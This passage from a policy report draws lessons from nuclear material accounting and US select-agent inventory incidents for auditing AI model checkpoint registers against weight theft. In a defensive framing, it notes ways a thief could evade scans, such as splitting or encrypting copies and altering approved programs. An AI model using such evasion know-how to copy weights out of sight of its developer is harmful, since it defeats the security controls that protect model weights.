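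CDC and APHIS had already tried to deal with this. In 2012 they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in 2015 they added that CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories belonging to the agriculture department, which includes APHIS. But after the 2015 change, APHIS led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories, including one of its own. APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. Nobody was responsible for making sure that the agencies followed the agreement.

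Officials also defended the arrangement, saying that inspectors could ask the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar techniques and that the CDC part of the programme could respond quickly to emergencies because it was in an office that specialised in them. CDC had moved its inspectors into that office in 2003 partly because the office had no registered laboratories. GAO acknowledged that, with one exception, the agencies' laboratories were in different divisions from the inspectors.

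The health and agriculture departments agreed with GAO's recommendations, and GAO now lists all 11 as implemented. Since December 2017, a joint procedure has required APHIS to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC to lead inspections of APHIS's, and the two directors check this before each inspection. An external review completed in March 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence. By September 2020 the programme had acted on several of them, and a senior official said that an independent board would regularly assess the remaining risks. CDC and APHIS still run the programme, because GAO had asked it to assess and manage its conflicts of interest, not to leave the two agencies.

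GAO's other main criticism was about how inspectors spent their time. Many experts and laboratory representatives thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials and reading inventory records. One complaint was that they checked whether a nickname such as "Rob" in one record matched "Robert" in another. The experts argued that counting did little to prevent theft, because someone could secretly take a sample from a vial and grow more from it, and the inventory would still be correct. GAO noted that the recent high-profile incidents had involved safety, not security. It also noted that, according to programme officials and documents, laboratories had reported no thefts since reporting began in 2003.

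APHIS officials replied that the programme was mandated to focus on security, and that inspectors can check whether a door has a lock more easily than whether people work safely behind it. The difficulty is real, but it is a poor reason to count vials. A better reason is that inventory checks expose laboratories that have lost control of their records. In 2024 the programme referred one organisation to APHIS's investigators for failing to comply with the inventory and record-keeping rules, which could lead to a fine. Since GAO's report, the programme has begun to schedule inspections by risk, using scores based on an organisation's size, the agents it holds and its past violations.

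Staffing limits what any inspectorate can do. In 2017 CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11, for 276 laboratories. In 2016 CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to issue its inspection reports, and about 27 per cent missed the programme's 30-day target. Reporting has since become faster. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) says it issued 164 final reports in 2025, 88 per cent of them on time, with an average of 19 days. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were delayed because a 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn restricted the programme to part of its work.

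The programme does not appear to delegate inspections to private auditors. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take this as evidence that a government can hire people able to inspect difficult technical work, as long as it keeps training them and gets regular outside advice. They add that governments have struggled to hire AI experts, so the approach may be hard to copy for AI. They also consider whether checklists make inspections easier to game, because laboratories know what inspectors will ask. The evidence is mixed, but they suggest unannounced visits and frequent changes to the checklist.

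### Auditing a checkpoint register

Krawec assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools for use in AI. The counterpart to the physical inventory listing is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because a central body would need the power to demand it. The report doesn't list checkpoints, and an inspector's count of the storage units wouldn't reveal which files are on them.

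The low rating applies to compulsory declarations to an outside authority. A developer can audit its own checkpoint register without an outside authority. Software would check that each copy in the register is where it should be and has the right hash, and would also search storage for hazardous checkpoints that nobody has listed. The second check is more useful for security, and RAND recommends that developers look for such untracked copies.

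Finding unlisted copies is also much harder. A developer can sample storage locations instead of items, but if one unlisted copy is on one of 1,000 servers, the developer has to scan 990 of them for a 99 per cent chance of finding it. A hash search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a checkpoint that somebody had compressed, encrypted or split into pieces. The software could also flag any very large file that no one can explain, though a careful thief could keep the pieces small. A scan also can't reach a laptop or an outside server that isn't on the developer's network. It is much more likely to find a copy left by mistake, such as one a researcher forgot, than one hidden deliberately.

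The access logs would need a separate review. Every time somebody reads a hazardous checkpoint, the log should show an approved person or program, an approved machine and a purpose that matches the register. Software can check every entry and flag exceptions for a person to investigate. These logs would be more informative than a laboratory's entry log, because they can record which file someone opened and how much of it they read. But they would still look normal if someone had changed an approved program to save an extra copy.

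The nuclear rules on false records apply to AI checkpoints almost without change. If the engineers who train models also maintain the register, they are checking their own work. A system administrator who can change permissions, delete files and edit the logs controls both security and accounting, like the better-placed of the two conspirators in the NRC rule. The developer could give the register to a team outside research and keep the logs on a system that the storage administrators can't alter. The sending and receiving teams could both sign for each new copy.

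Seals are a less helpful model. Like a seal, a hash reveals whether somebody has altered a file. But a thief has to break the seal to get at the plutonium, whereas reading a checkpoint leaves its hash unchanged.

The select-agent triggers would be easy to adopt. A developer could audit the relevant checkpoints when it moves them to another data centre, when a team leader leaves, and after any suspected theft. When an engineer resigns, the audit would look for unlisted copies that person made. Checking only 10 per cent would make little sense in that case, since a single extra copy matters and software can search the person's whole record.

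An outside auditor could test whether the register is complete by checking it against other sources, as the IAEA does. The developer's own staff might not do this. If an Anthropic register listed a tested production model without its helpful-only version, for example, the auditor would have reason to ask why. Cloud companies that run copies of the models keep their own records, which would serve as a second count, like the receiver's measurement of a nuclear shipment. Published safety reports, training logs and the records of outside testers would provide further checks. Krawec's most feasible proposal is a public database of announcements, papers and news about AI models, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use. It could help an auditor list the checkpoints a company ought to have, although it would miss any the company had never mentioned.

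It is unclear whether any outside evaluator or auditor has a mandate to check a developer's checkpoint inventory. The European Commission could presumably ask to see the registry that the Code of Practice calls for, but reading it would be a much weaker check than testing it. Evaluators who measure a model's capabilities need access to the model, not the inventory, so a developer's promise to admit them would not by itself let them see the inventory. A law requiring audits of a developer's safety plan would have the same gap unless the plan included the inventory. Security auditors are better placed, but in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still listed protocols for such audits as something to be developed.

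Independence would also be a problem for checkpoint audits. CDC and APHIS reduced their conflict of interest by inspecting each other's laboratories, but competing AI developers would be unlikely to let each other inspect their storage systems. The remaining options are government inspectors, who may be hard to recruit, and private firms paid by the developer. A private auditor would be more credible if its contract let it choose which servers to scan, run its own scanning software and arrive unannounced. Otherwise the developer would in effect be selecting the sample, and the auditor's 99 per cent figure would mean very little.

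## Nuclear discrepancies: the rules and what past ones turned out to be

A mismatch found in a count or an audit has to be explained, and NRC rules set a procedure for doing this at sites with a formula quantity. Past cases show that explaining a difference can take a plant years, and some plants never have.

### From alarm to explanation

eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* defines three kinds of alarm. An item may be out of its recorded place or show signs of tampering. Material may seem to be flowing where there should be no flow, for instance through a line that operators have closed. Or a process-monitoring test may give a result beyond its alarm limit. A large inventory difference (ID) in the six-monthly count is not on this list. The site has to investigate and report that too, but on the slower timetable for closing the books.

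The time allowed to resolve an alarm varies by site, because each site proposes its own limits in its accounting plan and the NRC approves them. If staff have not resolved an alarm within its limit, federal regulations (eCFR) require the site to telephone the NRC within 24 hours, or on the next scheduled workday if a weekend or holiday falls in between. For example, if a plan allows three days and an alarm sounds on a Tuesday morning, the limit runs out on Friday morning. The 24 hours end on Saturday, so the site can wait until Monday to call, six days after the alarm.

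The site may consider an alarm resolved if a clerical or computational error was clearly the cause, if staff have identified some other assignable cause, or if they have substantiated that no material was lost. If a clerk swapped two digits, anyone can correct the entry and see the difference disappear. But an assignable cause such as a deposit inside a pipe may rest on a rough estimate, and the regulation doesn't set a standard of evidence for it, so much depends on the site's approved plan and on how sceptical the inspectors are.

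If the estimated loss is abrupt and exceeds 5 formula kilograms, the site must suspend the processing related to the alarm until it has finished the planned checks. Stopping keeps the evidence in place. The site may continue if a shutdown would make the alarm harder to resolve, and a continuous process may run for 24 hours while staff check the records and calculations for mistakes. Either way, the site must tell the NRC within 24 hours that it has started its procedure for resolving the alarm. A loss is abrupt if it occurred between two consecutive tests of the same process, so gradual theft would not cause a shutdown under this rule.

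After a real loss, the site has to work out how much is gone, return any misplaced material if it can, correct the records and, where appropriate, change its system to prevent a repeat. It also has much less time to report. Under eCFR's *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production*, anyone licensed to hold a gram or more must notify the NRC within an hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft. Inventory differences are sensibly exempt, because otherwise a processing plant would have to call after almost every count. The physical protection rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also require a report within an hour if there is reason to believe that somebody has stolen material, or has tried or threatened to.

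The hour therefore starts when staff discover a loss or have reason to suspect theft, which may be some time after they find an unexplained discrepancy. Until then, the site has some room to keep treating an awkward result as a measurement problem.

Sites must also be able to check quickly whether an alleged theft is real. Good records can show whether someone who claims to have stolen plutonium could have done so. A developer could use a checkpoint register in the same way. If a hacker claimed to have stolen a model's weights, the developer could pick a random section of the file and ask for its hash, which the hacker could supply only with access to that section.

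### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The alarm procedure had not changed as of August 2026, when the eCFR still showed the text last amended in December 2002. The NRC has made two small changes to other provisions of the accounting rules. In December 2025 it set a provision on who may issue binding interpretations of those rules to expire in January 2027, though it can postpone that date. In March 2026 it added reactors licensed under its new Part 53 to the list of facilities excluded from the formula-quantity rules.

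Most proposals still in progress would not change the accounting rules. Of the planned proposals listed by the Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026), only the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would amend Part 74. NRC slides show that the new rules for these reactors would have their own accounting subpart. Since the formula-quantity rules already exclude ordinary power reactors, the most likely effect is another exemption of the same kind, with no change to alarms at fuel plants.

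The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, matters more because it could change the second of the one-hour reports. It would revise the rules on physical protection, including how sites notify the NRC of security events. The one-hour report in Part 74 would stay. The NRC expects the package of security changes to save industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

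The agency has also dropped a 2007 proposal to revise security and accounting requirements for a waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, according to ANS's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the first major reactor rule finalized under the order, in October 2026, concerns test data from government demonstration reactors.

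### Plutonium stuck in the machinery at Tokai

Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai opened in 1988 and mixed plutonium and uranium powders into reactor fuel, largely with automated equipment inside gloveboxes. Fine powder settled on the machines and the walls. By 1994 this residue contained about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against the civilian use of plutonium, publicised the figure that May.

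The plant's state-owned operator and the IAEA replied that the plutonium was not missing. The operator had declared it as holdup, and inspectors knew it was inside the gloveboxes. But their reply did not resolve the measurement problem. A 15 per cent error in an estimate of 70 kilograms of holdup is 10.5 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity, so somebody could have removed enough plutonium for a bomb without making the estimate look wrong.

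To get a better figure, the operator had to clean out the gloveboxes and replace old equipment, which the Nuclear Control Institute estimated cost about $100 million. In November 1996 the operator reported that it had reduced the difference to less than 10 kilograms, which was still close to one significant quantity. Its initial explanation was largely right, but took more than two years to confirm.

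Material in the gloveboxes was a correct explanation for the discrepancy at Tokai, but it didn't establish whether all the missing material was there. The same explanation would fit a difference of 60 kilograms as easily as one of 70. It becomes strong evidence only when staff recover the material and weigh it.

### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid to separate the uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 staff sent a remote camera into one of its sealed concrete cells and found the floor covered in the resulting solution. About 83 cubic metres had escaped from a broken pipe, according to the Health and Safety Executive, then Britain's nuclear safety regulator. The leaked solution contained roughly 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

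The pipe fed a tank in which the plant measured the solution for its accounts. The tank hung free so that staff could weigh it, and its movement gradually cracked the pipe. The operator's inquiry concluded that the pipe may have started to fail in July or August 2004 and that it broke completely in January 2005. The leak therefore lasted about three months after the break, and perhaps nine months in all. The solution stayed inside the cell, which was built to contain leaks, and the plant recovered it. Nobody was hurt. In 2006 a court fined the operator £500,000.

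Safeguards staff found that the plant was measuring much less material than the fuel should have contained, and the shortfall eventually prompted the camera search that found the leak. The inquiry noted that the accounting system existed to give an overall balance and did not track material in real time, so it was not meant to serve as an alarm. Samples and level readings from the cell's sump would have shown sooner that liquid was collecting there, but staff missed or misjudged them. The inquiry blamed a complacent culture in which people did not expect a fairly new plant to leak.

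At THORP, it would have been wrong to assume that a very large difference meant the accounts had failed, although Coleman's view that this is the probable explanation at a US fuel plant is a reasonable starting point. The case also suggests that better figures would not have been enough, because the plant already had data that pointed to a loss and nobody was obliged to stop the process when the data first looked odd. The NRC's rule that a site must suspend processing fills that gap, at least for the US plants it covers. The rule would not have applied automatically to THORP even if the plant had been in the United States, because the formula-quantity rules exclude plants that reprocess irradiated fuel.

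A slower or smaller leak could have gone unnoticed for longer. The IAEA expects the measurement error in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance to be about 1 per cent of the amount processed. For a plant that processes 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the error is about 50 kilograms, and three times that is 150 kilograms. The entire THORP loss would only just stand out in such a plant's yearly balance.

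Two months before the discovery, the British government had published an unrelated shortfall of 29.6 kilograms of plutonium in Sellafield's accounts for 2003–04. Officials attributed it to ordinary measurement uncertainty and saw no evidence of a real loss. They were probably right, since that accounting year ended before the pipe seems to have begun leaking. But an outsider who saw only the two totals could not have told that one was probably harmless and the other came from an acid leak.

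### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed highly enriched uranium, much of it owned by the government, at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, found that the plant had lost about 178 kilograms since it opened in 1957. The commission attributed 84 kilograms to known causes such as waste but could not explain the other 94.

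NUMEC suggested that much of the missing uranium was in its buried waste, but a search of the burial pits found only a small part of it. The company then paid the government more than $1 million for the missing material. At the time, the commission relied heavily on the price of uranium to make companies look after it, so a shortage was partly a debt, which a company could pay without anybody knowing where the uranium had gone.

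Suspicion fell on Israel because the company's president, Zalman Shapiro, had business and personal ties there. The FBI investigated more than once, and some CIA officials came to believe that the uranium had gone into Israel's weapons programme. Shapiro denied any diversion until his death in 2016, and prosecutors never charged anyone with it. Workers who later dismantled the plant found uranium that had soaked into the building and collected in its equipment, which gives some support to an innocent explanation. It is hard to say how much of the 1965 shortage this accounts for, especially since the plant operated for years afterwards. A later Energy Department history gives a larger difference for the site, about 269 kilograms up to 1968.

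GAO reviewed the affair in a 1978 report subtitled *13 Years of Contradiction and Confusion*. It could not determine whether a diversion had taken place. The CIA and the FBI had refused it access to important documents. GAO thought a timely, joint effort by the agencies involved might have solved the case, but so much time had passed that it had become very difficult to solve.

Today's rules would make it harder for such a gap to build up over eight years. Spread evenly over 16 six-month periods, 94 kilograms is about 5.9 kilograms per period, nearly 20 times the fixed 300-gram threshold. At a plant with an active inventory of 1,000 kilograms, the other limit, three times the standard error (SEID), could be no more than about 3 kilograms, so a loss of 5.9 kilograms would exceed it almost every time. The first investigation would have started within months. It might still not have found the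 uranium, because GAO criticized slow and divided investigators as much as the accounts.

### The national totals

The largest unexplained differences are in the US government's accounts. In 1996 the Energy Department published a history of its plutonium from 1944 to 1994, with a cumulative ID of 2.8 tonnes. Its 2012 update, which ran to 2009, put the figure at 2.4 tonnes, about 2 per cent of the plutonium the government had ever acquired. A matching history of highly enriched uranium gives a cumulative ID of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 up to 1996, less than half of 1 per cent. By the IAEA's significant quantities, these amounts equal 300 bombs' worth of plutonium and 128 of uranium.

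The department blames the missing tonnes of plutonium on poor measurements of waste and scrap, material left in equipment, and errors in the records, particularly from the early Cold War, when the weapons plants put production ahead of bookkeeping. Nobody seriously thinks that thieves took that much. Some of the plutonium has turned up in equipment, including about 28 kilograms that the department reported in 1990 in the ventilation ducts at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. Other searches failed. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at these sites, describes one in 1969 in which staff tried to explain a discrepancy of more than 40 kilograms. They flushed and inspected every vessel, sump and catch basin and recovered less than a tenth of it.

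Experts also disagree about where most of the material is. Charles Ferguson, a former president of the Federation of American Scientists, thinks most of it probably went out in waste and releases to the environment. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative journalism group, emphasised pipes, filters and faulty paperwork. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants proof, because plutonium in a duct can be recovered in a clean-out, but old discharges, such as those in 1952, can no longer be measured.

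Random measurement error probably can't explain the total. If the national plutonium balance had a random error of 100 kilograms every year, the errors over 65 years would typically add up to 100 × √65, or about 800 kilograms, in either direction. The actual difference is a shortage three times that size. This points to an error that repeated in the same direction, such as waste that regularly contained more plutonium than staff recorded. But the 100 kilograms is only a guess, and a much larger yearly error would weaken the argument.

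A small theft would not show up in these totals. Ten kilograms of plutonium, more than a significant quantity, is about 0.4 per cent of 2.4 tonnes. Siegel and colleagues estimate that uncertainties in the world's inventories amount to enough material for many thousands of weapons. During the Cold War, they write, governments did not consider errors of that size strategically important, but a single weapon's worth matters far more when the concern is a terrorist group. They urge other nuclear-armed states to publish one-time declarations of what they have produced and used, as the United States and Britain have done. Such declarations let outsiders see how large the gap is, though they won't find the missing material.

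### What guards, seals and detectors add

People who run nuclear sites reply that accounting was never supposed to catch thieves on its own. Guards control the gates. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored containers, and radiation detectors at the exits, called portal monitors, check people as they leave. When an ID is too large, investigators also look for signs that someone got past these defences. If they find none, theft becomes a less likely explanation.

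To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in 10,000 inventories, holdup and bookkeeping mistakes push 500 differences over the limit, and a theft causes one more. An investigator who knows only that a difference exceeded the limit faces odds of about 500 to 1 against theft. If the other defences would show some sign of nine in ten thefts, and they show nothing, the odds against theft rise to about 5,000 to 1. The investigator can then reasonably spend most of the effort looking for holdup and bookkeeping mistakes.

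The same numbers help explain why a real loss can go unrecognised. After hundreds of harmless differences, staff learn to expect the next one to be harmless too. The calculation also assumes that the defences fail independently, but an insider who knows where the cameras point, when the exit monitor is out of order and how the accounts allow for holdup could defeat several at once. An exit monitor that raises no alarms also provides little evidence about a period when the plant didn't have one, which limits what anyone can now conclude about Apollo.

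The reply is strongest where the other defences produce good records, because investigators of an old discrepancy can then check seal numbers, camera footage and entry logs. Without such records, a finding of "no evidence of theft" may only mean that nobody collected any evidence.

If a checkpoint copy were missing from its registered location, staff would be tempted to accept any plausible explanation. Software routinely deletes old files, so "the clean-up job probably removed it" could become the equivalent of "it is in the gloveboxes" for missing nuclear material. A developer could avoid this by treating the case as resolved only when a deletion log identified the missing copy, and by requiring the team to tell someone outside it if the case was still unresolved by a set deadline.

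## Select-agent discrepancies: the rules and what past ones turned out to be

A nuclear site may have several days to resolve an alarm before it must call the NRC, but a laboratory that can't account for a vial of plague bacteria must report it immediately, even though someone probably used the vial and forgot to record it.

### What a laboratory must do

Under the rules in the eCFR, a laboratory must explain any discrepancy in writing, including extra vials as well as missing ones, and keep the explanation for three years.

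As soon as staff discover the theft or loss of a select agent, the laboratory must notify CDC or APHIS by telephone, fax or email, and tell the appropriate law-enforcement agencies. The Federal Select Agent Program defines a theft as an unlawful taking and a loss as a failure to account for an agent, so a laboratory must report a missing vial even if nobody suspects a crime. The laboratory names the agent and strain, estimates how much is missing and when it disappeared, gives the building and room, and lists the agencies it has told or plans to tell. It then has seven calendar days to send a completed APHIS/CDC Form 3.

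The laboratory must report a loss even if it soon finds the vial or identifies who took it. Without this rule, staff could find a missing vial after a week and say nothing, and the government would hear only about vials that were never found. In one of the nine losses reported in 2024, the laboratory recovered the material after reporting the loss.

Shipments have a separate deadline. If a package hasn't arrived within 48 hours of the expected delivery time, the recipient must notify CDC or APHIS immediately. The agencies must authorise each shipment in advance, so they already know what should be in the package.

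After a loss, staff should start counting the investigator's whole collection within 48 hours. The programme passes the report to the FBI, which looks for signs of a crime. If the laboratory seems to have broken the rules, for example by keeping poor records, the programme can also refer it to the health department's inspector general or to APHIS's enforcement branch for a possible fine. It has referred zero to seven organisations a year since 2015. Early reports to Congress, which CDC (2017) released under the Freedom of Information Act, include a $425,000 penalty after a cow in a herd next to a research site tested positive for brucellosis in 2008.

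Every registered laboratory must have a written response plan that covers inventory discrepancies, and must test it with a drill or exercise at least once a year. The laboratory must also give staff the contact details of the inspectors general's hotlines, where they can report concerns anonymously. An employee can therefore report a loss even if a manager would rather not.

### One vial is enough

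The select-agent rules have no statistical tolerance, whereas nuclear plants may disregard an inventory difference that measurement error could explain. Vials are separate items, like sealed fuel rods, so there is no measurement error to allow for. A laboratory that should have 5,000 vials and finds 4,999 must report a loss unless it can account for the missing vial.

The drawback is that ordinary mistakes regularly cause alarms. If a laboratory has 50,000 vials and one record in 10,000 contains an error, a full count will show about five discrepancies even if nobody has stolen anything.

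Laboratories track toxins by amount, and the rules for toxins leave more to their judgement. If the records show 2,000 milligrams of ricin and the scale shows 1,960, staff have to explain the difference in writing, but the notification rule doesn't specify when a difference becomes a loss, or how long staff may search neighbouring racks for a vial before they have to treat it as lost. Many laboratories seem to report when in doubt. In 2008 laboratories submitted 154 forms, according to CDC, and officials decided that 38 of them did not describe a reportable loss or release.

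### What the reported losses turned out to be

The health and agriculture departments must tell Congress every year about the thefts, losses and releases that laboratories have reported. Their first report covers February 2003 to December 2006 and includes 28 possible losses. In ten of these cases, the laboratory could not account for vials. Investigators attributed all ten to poor record-keeping and referred five of the cases for possible enforcement.

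Twelve more cases were shipments that had not gone out as planned. Three involved infected mice missing from their cages, and investigators believed that other mice had eaten them or that staff had accidentally sterilised them along with the bedding. Two packages had only been delayed, one of them by a hurricane. The FBI traced another to Belgium, where it had been incinerated.

Later reports follow a similar pattern. The 2020 figures come from USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), and the 2024 figures from the Federal Select Agent Program. Cases listed as open were still under investigation when the departments reported.

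| Period | Reported losses | Errors in records or counting | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 28 | 10 | 12 shipments that did not go out as planned, 3 cases of missing mice, 2 late packages, 1 package incinerated |
| 2007 | 9 | 2 | 1 package lost by a courier, 1 case of vials sterilised by mistake, 5 open |
| 2008 | 13 | 7 (4 still open) | 3 cases of missing animals or carcasses, 2 packages later recovered, 1 vial that arrived empty |
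| 2009 | 17 | 14 | 3 cases of samples discarded without proper records |
| 2010 | 25 | 23 | 1 shipment later recovered, 1 open |
| 2011 | 12 | 12 | None |
| 2012 | 9 | 6 | 1 probably thrown out with medical waste, 2 open |
| 2020 | 13 | 4 | 9 cases of samples destroyed by mistake |
| 2024 | 9 | 8 | 1 recovered |

From 2009 to 2012, investigators attributed 55 of 63 reported losses to errors in records or counting. None of these reports includes a confirmed theft. Judicial Watch's *records reveal safety lapses violations at us labs* quotes the 2019 report, which lists 13 losses and no thefts. Laboratories report far more releases than losses, with 273 in 2024, but a release is a spill or an exposure, so the material isn't missing. Unregistered laboratories, such as those that test patients' samples, reported 190 of the 273.

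The 2024 figures, which the Federal Select Agent Program published in September 2025, appear to be the latest. The 2025 figures will be hard to compare with them. The government removed five agents from the list in January 2025, according to the program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Three of the five are *Brucella* bacteria, the agents laboratories most often registered with CDC in 2024. Laboratories no longer have to report missing vials of these bacteria, so the number of reported losses could fall even if record-keeping doesn't improve.

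The departments use the word "confirmed" narrowly. They counted no confirmed losses for 2003 to 2006, despite the ten cases of unaccounted vials and the package that burned in Belgium. The only confirmed loss up to 2012 was a package in 2007, which the FBI believed a courier had damaged and thrown away. The finding of "poor record-keeping" is also less certain than it sounds, because bad records could explain a missing vial but would look just as bad if somebody had taken it. The reports to Congress give little detail on how investigators ruled out theft.

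Most of these cases were probably mistakes, because, as GAO's experts pointed out, an insider who wanted a pathogen could take a few drops and leave the vial. For the same reason, the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a pathogen.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a flask that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, kept for his own research. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, counting containers would not have revealed the theft.

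### Recorded but missing: Galveston, 2013

An inventory can be wrong in at least four ways. A vial may be lost, or it may be in the freezer but not in the records. Staff may have certified a sample as harmless when it isn't, or material may have been forgotten before record-keeping began. All four faults have led to well-known incidents at US laboratories and could also occur with AI checkpoints.

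In March 2013 a routine internal inspection at the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas found that one of its five vials of Guanarito virus was missing. Rodents in Venezuela carry the virus, which causes an often fatal bleeding fever in people. The University of Texas Medical Branch, which runs the laboratory, notified the CDC and announced the loss within days. It found no sign of a break-in or wrongdoing, and thought the vial had probably stuck to a worker's glove, fallen to the floor and gone out with the waste, which the laboratory sterilises.

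Nobody could prove that the vial had been destroyed with the waste by mistake, because nothing identifiable would be left. But it was a reasonable guess, since staff had mistakenly destroyed the samples in nine of the 13 losses reported in 2020.

In a checkpoint register, the equivalent would be a listed copy that is no longer on its server, usually because someone deleted it. The software that deletes a file can update the register in the same step, so such errors should be rarer than in a laboratory, where a technician has to remember to update the record.

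A missing storage device, such as a backup tape or a drive in transit between data centres, should be reported immediately, as a laboratory would report a missing select agent. Encryption would lower the risk, unless the key was with the drive. The loss should be reported even if the drive is recovered, because whoever had it could have copied its contents.

### Present but unrecorded: Fort Detrick, 2009

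In early 2009 a spot check at the institute where Ivins worked, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, found 20 vials of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box that should have contained 16. That February the commander suspended most research on select agents so that staff could count everything in the freezers.

The count took about four months. Staff found 9,220 vials that were not in the institute's database, compared with a total stock of about 70,000. The unlisted vials included Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Scientists who had since left the institute had stored many of them, and some samples dated from the Korean War. The institute destroyed about half of the unlisted vials.

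The institute knew of nothing missing, so it had no loss to report. But a thief could have taken any of those vials without causing a discrepancy, because nobody had entered them in the records. The institute thought a theft very unlikely, but its database could not have shown whether one had happened.

To find such surplus vials, an auditor has to start from the freezer and look up each vial on the list. An auditor who starts from the list and looks for each entry will find shortages, but has no reason to open a box that isn't listed. The spot check at Fort Detrick exposed the problem because somebody compared what was in the box with the database.

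This fault is the most important of the four for a checkpoint register. An untracked copy of the kind RAND warned about has no protection beyond the security of the server it is on. A developer should expect its first full search to find many unlisted copies, and managers who treat each one as a scandal will discourage people from looking.

The search need not stop research for four months, since software can scan storage while other work continues. But if someone moves a file during the scan from a server the software hasn't reached to one it has already checked, the search will miss it. During the scan, the developer would have to freeze copying of its most dangerous checkpoints or log every copy staff make, much as a nuclear plant sets a cutoff before counting its material.

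### Wrongly certified as harmless: Dugway, 2015

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, treated anthrax spores with gamma radiation to kill them and sent them to laboratories developing ways to detect anthrax. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples, and CDC began an investigation. In a review that July, the Defense Department counted 86 laboratories in 20 states, Washington, DC, and seven other countries that had received live spores. By September the count had passed 190 laboratories, in all 50 states. Dugway still had 33 irradiated batches, and tests found live spores in 17 of them. Some people took antibiotics as a precaution, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

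Dugway had tested its batches after irradiating them. In its review, the department found no single cause for the failure, but blamed gaps in the science of killing spores with radiation and weaknesses in the tests for live spores. A test on a small part of a batch can easily miss a few live spores. Suppose a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from 5 per cent of a batch with 20 live spores. Each live spore has a 95 per cent chance of being in the untested part, so the chance that the test finds nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 100 live spores, it would be less than 1 per cent.

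GAO reported in 2016 that it had found 11 cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015, in addition to the ten the select-agent programme knew of. According to USDA and HHS, laboratories reported two releases in 2020 that followed a failure to inactivate or remove an agent, after the government had tightened the rules on inactivation certificates.

An inventory cannot detect live material that has been recorded as dead. Dugway had taken the samples off its books as dead, so a count would have matched its records. Finding the fault required testing the samples, and a laboratory that had received one was the first to find live bacteria.

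A developer would make the same mistake if it removed a checkpoint's dangerous abilities, certified the result and sent it to outside partners, and one of them later restored the abilities. One failed test would show that every identical copy was unsafe, but finding them all would be harder. The Pentagon's count rose for months, partly because laboratories had passed samples on to others. To avoid this, the register would have to track who received a certified checkpoint, and recipients would have to record anyone they gave it to. That would bring back some of the paperwork that certification is meant to remove. Even then, the developer could only ask recipients to delete their copies, and would have little way to confirm that they had.

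### Forgotten before records began: Bethesda, 2014

In July 2014, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff found old cardboard boxes in a cold storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. The boxes contained 327 vials, six of which were labeled as variola, the smallpox virus. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s. CDC had them flown to Atlanta and grew live virus from two of the six.

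Under an international agreement, only two laboratories, one at CDC and one in Siberia, may keep smallpox virus. But for decades a third stock sat in unlisted boxes in the cold room of a laboratory that passed from NIH to FDA in 1972. NIH then searched its other laboratories and found other dangerous material in the wrong places, including a bottle of ricin about a century old.

Discoveries of unregistered agents are fairly common. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), a proposal to revise the agriculture department's rules, reports at least 100 since 2003. Many of the samples were left behind by departing researchers whose collections no one took over. Some were labeled with obsolete pathogen names, and some laboratories had stopped using the material decades before the rules existed.

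AI developers are much younger than NIH, but they have changed storage systems and lost staff, and they may not have kept a full list of their checkpoints. Some will have old files that nobody remembers. Stored smallpox became more dangerous over time because countries had stopped vaccinating, whereas an old model usually becomes less dangerous each year as stronger ones become publicly available. A developer could therefore register its newest and most capable checkpoints first and work backwards, but it should register a few old files early, such as helpful-only versions and models with extra training in biology.

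### The proposal on discovered agents

Laboratories have often reported discovered agents on Form 3, which is meant for thefts, losses and releases. In January 2024, APHIS proposed defining a discovery as the finding of an agent or toxin by someone who did not know it existed. This would include a vial that a registered laboratory finds outside its inventory, as well as any select agent that an unregistered laboratory finds. The finder would have to report it immediately, and the health and agriculture departments planned a new Form 6 for these reports. APHIS described the reporting duty as its longstanding policy, which it wanted to write into the regulations.

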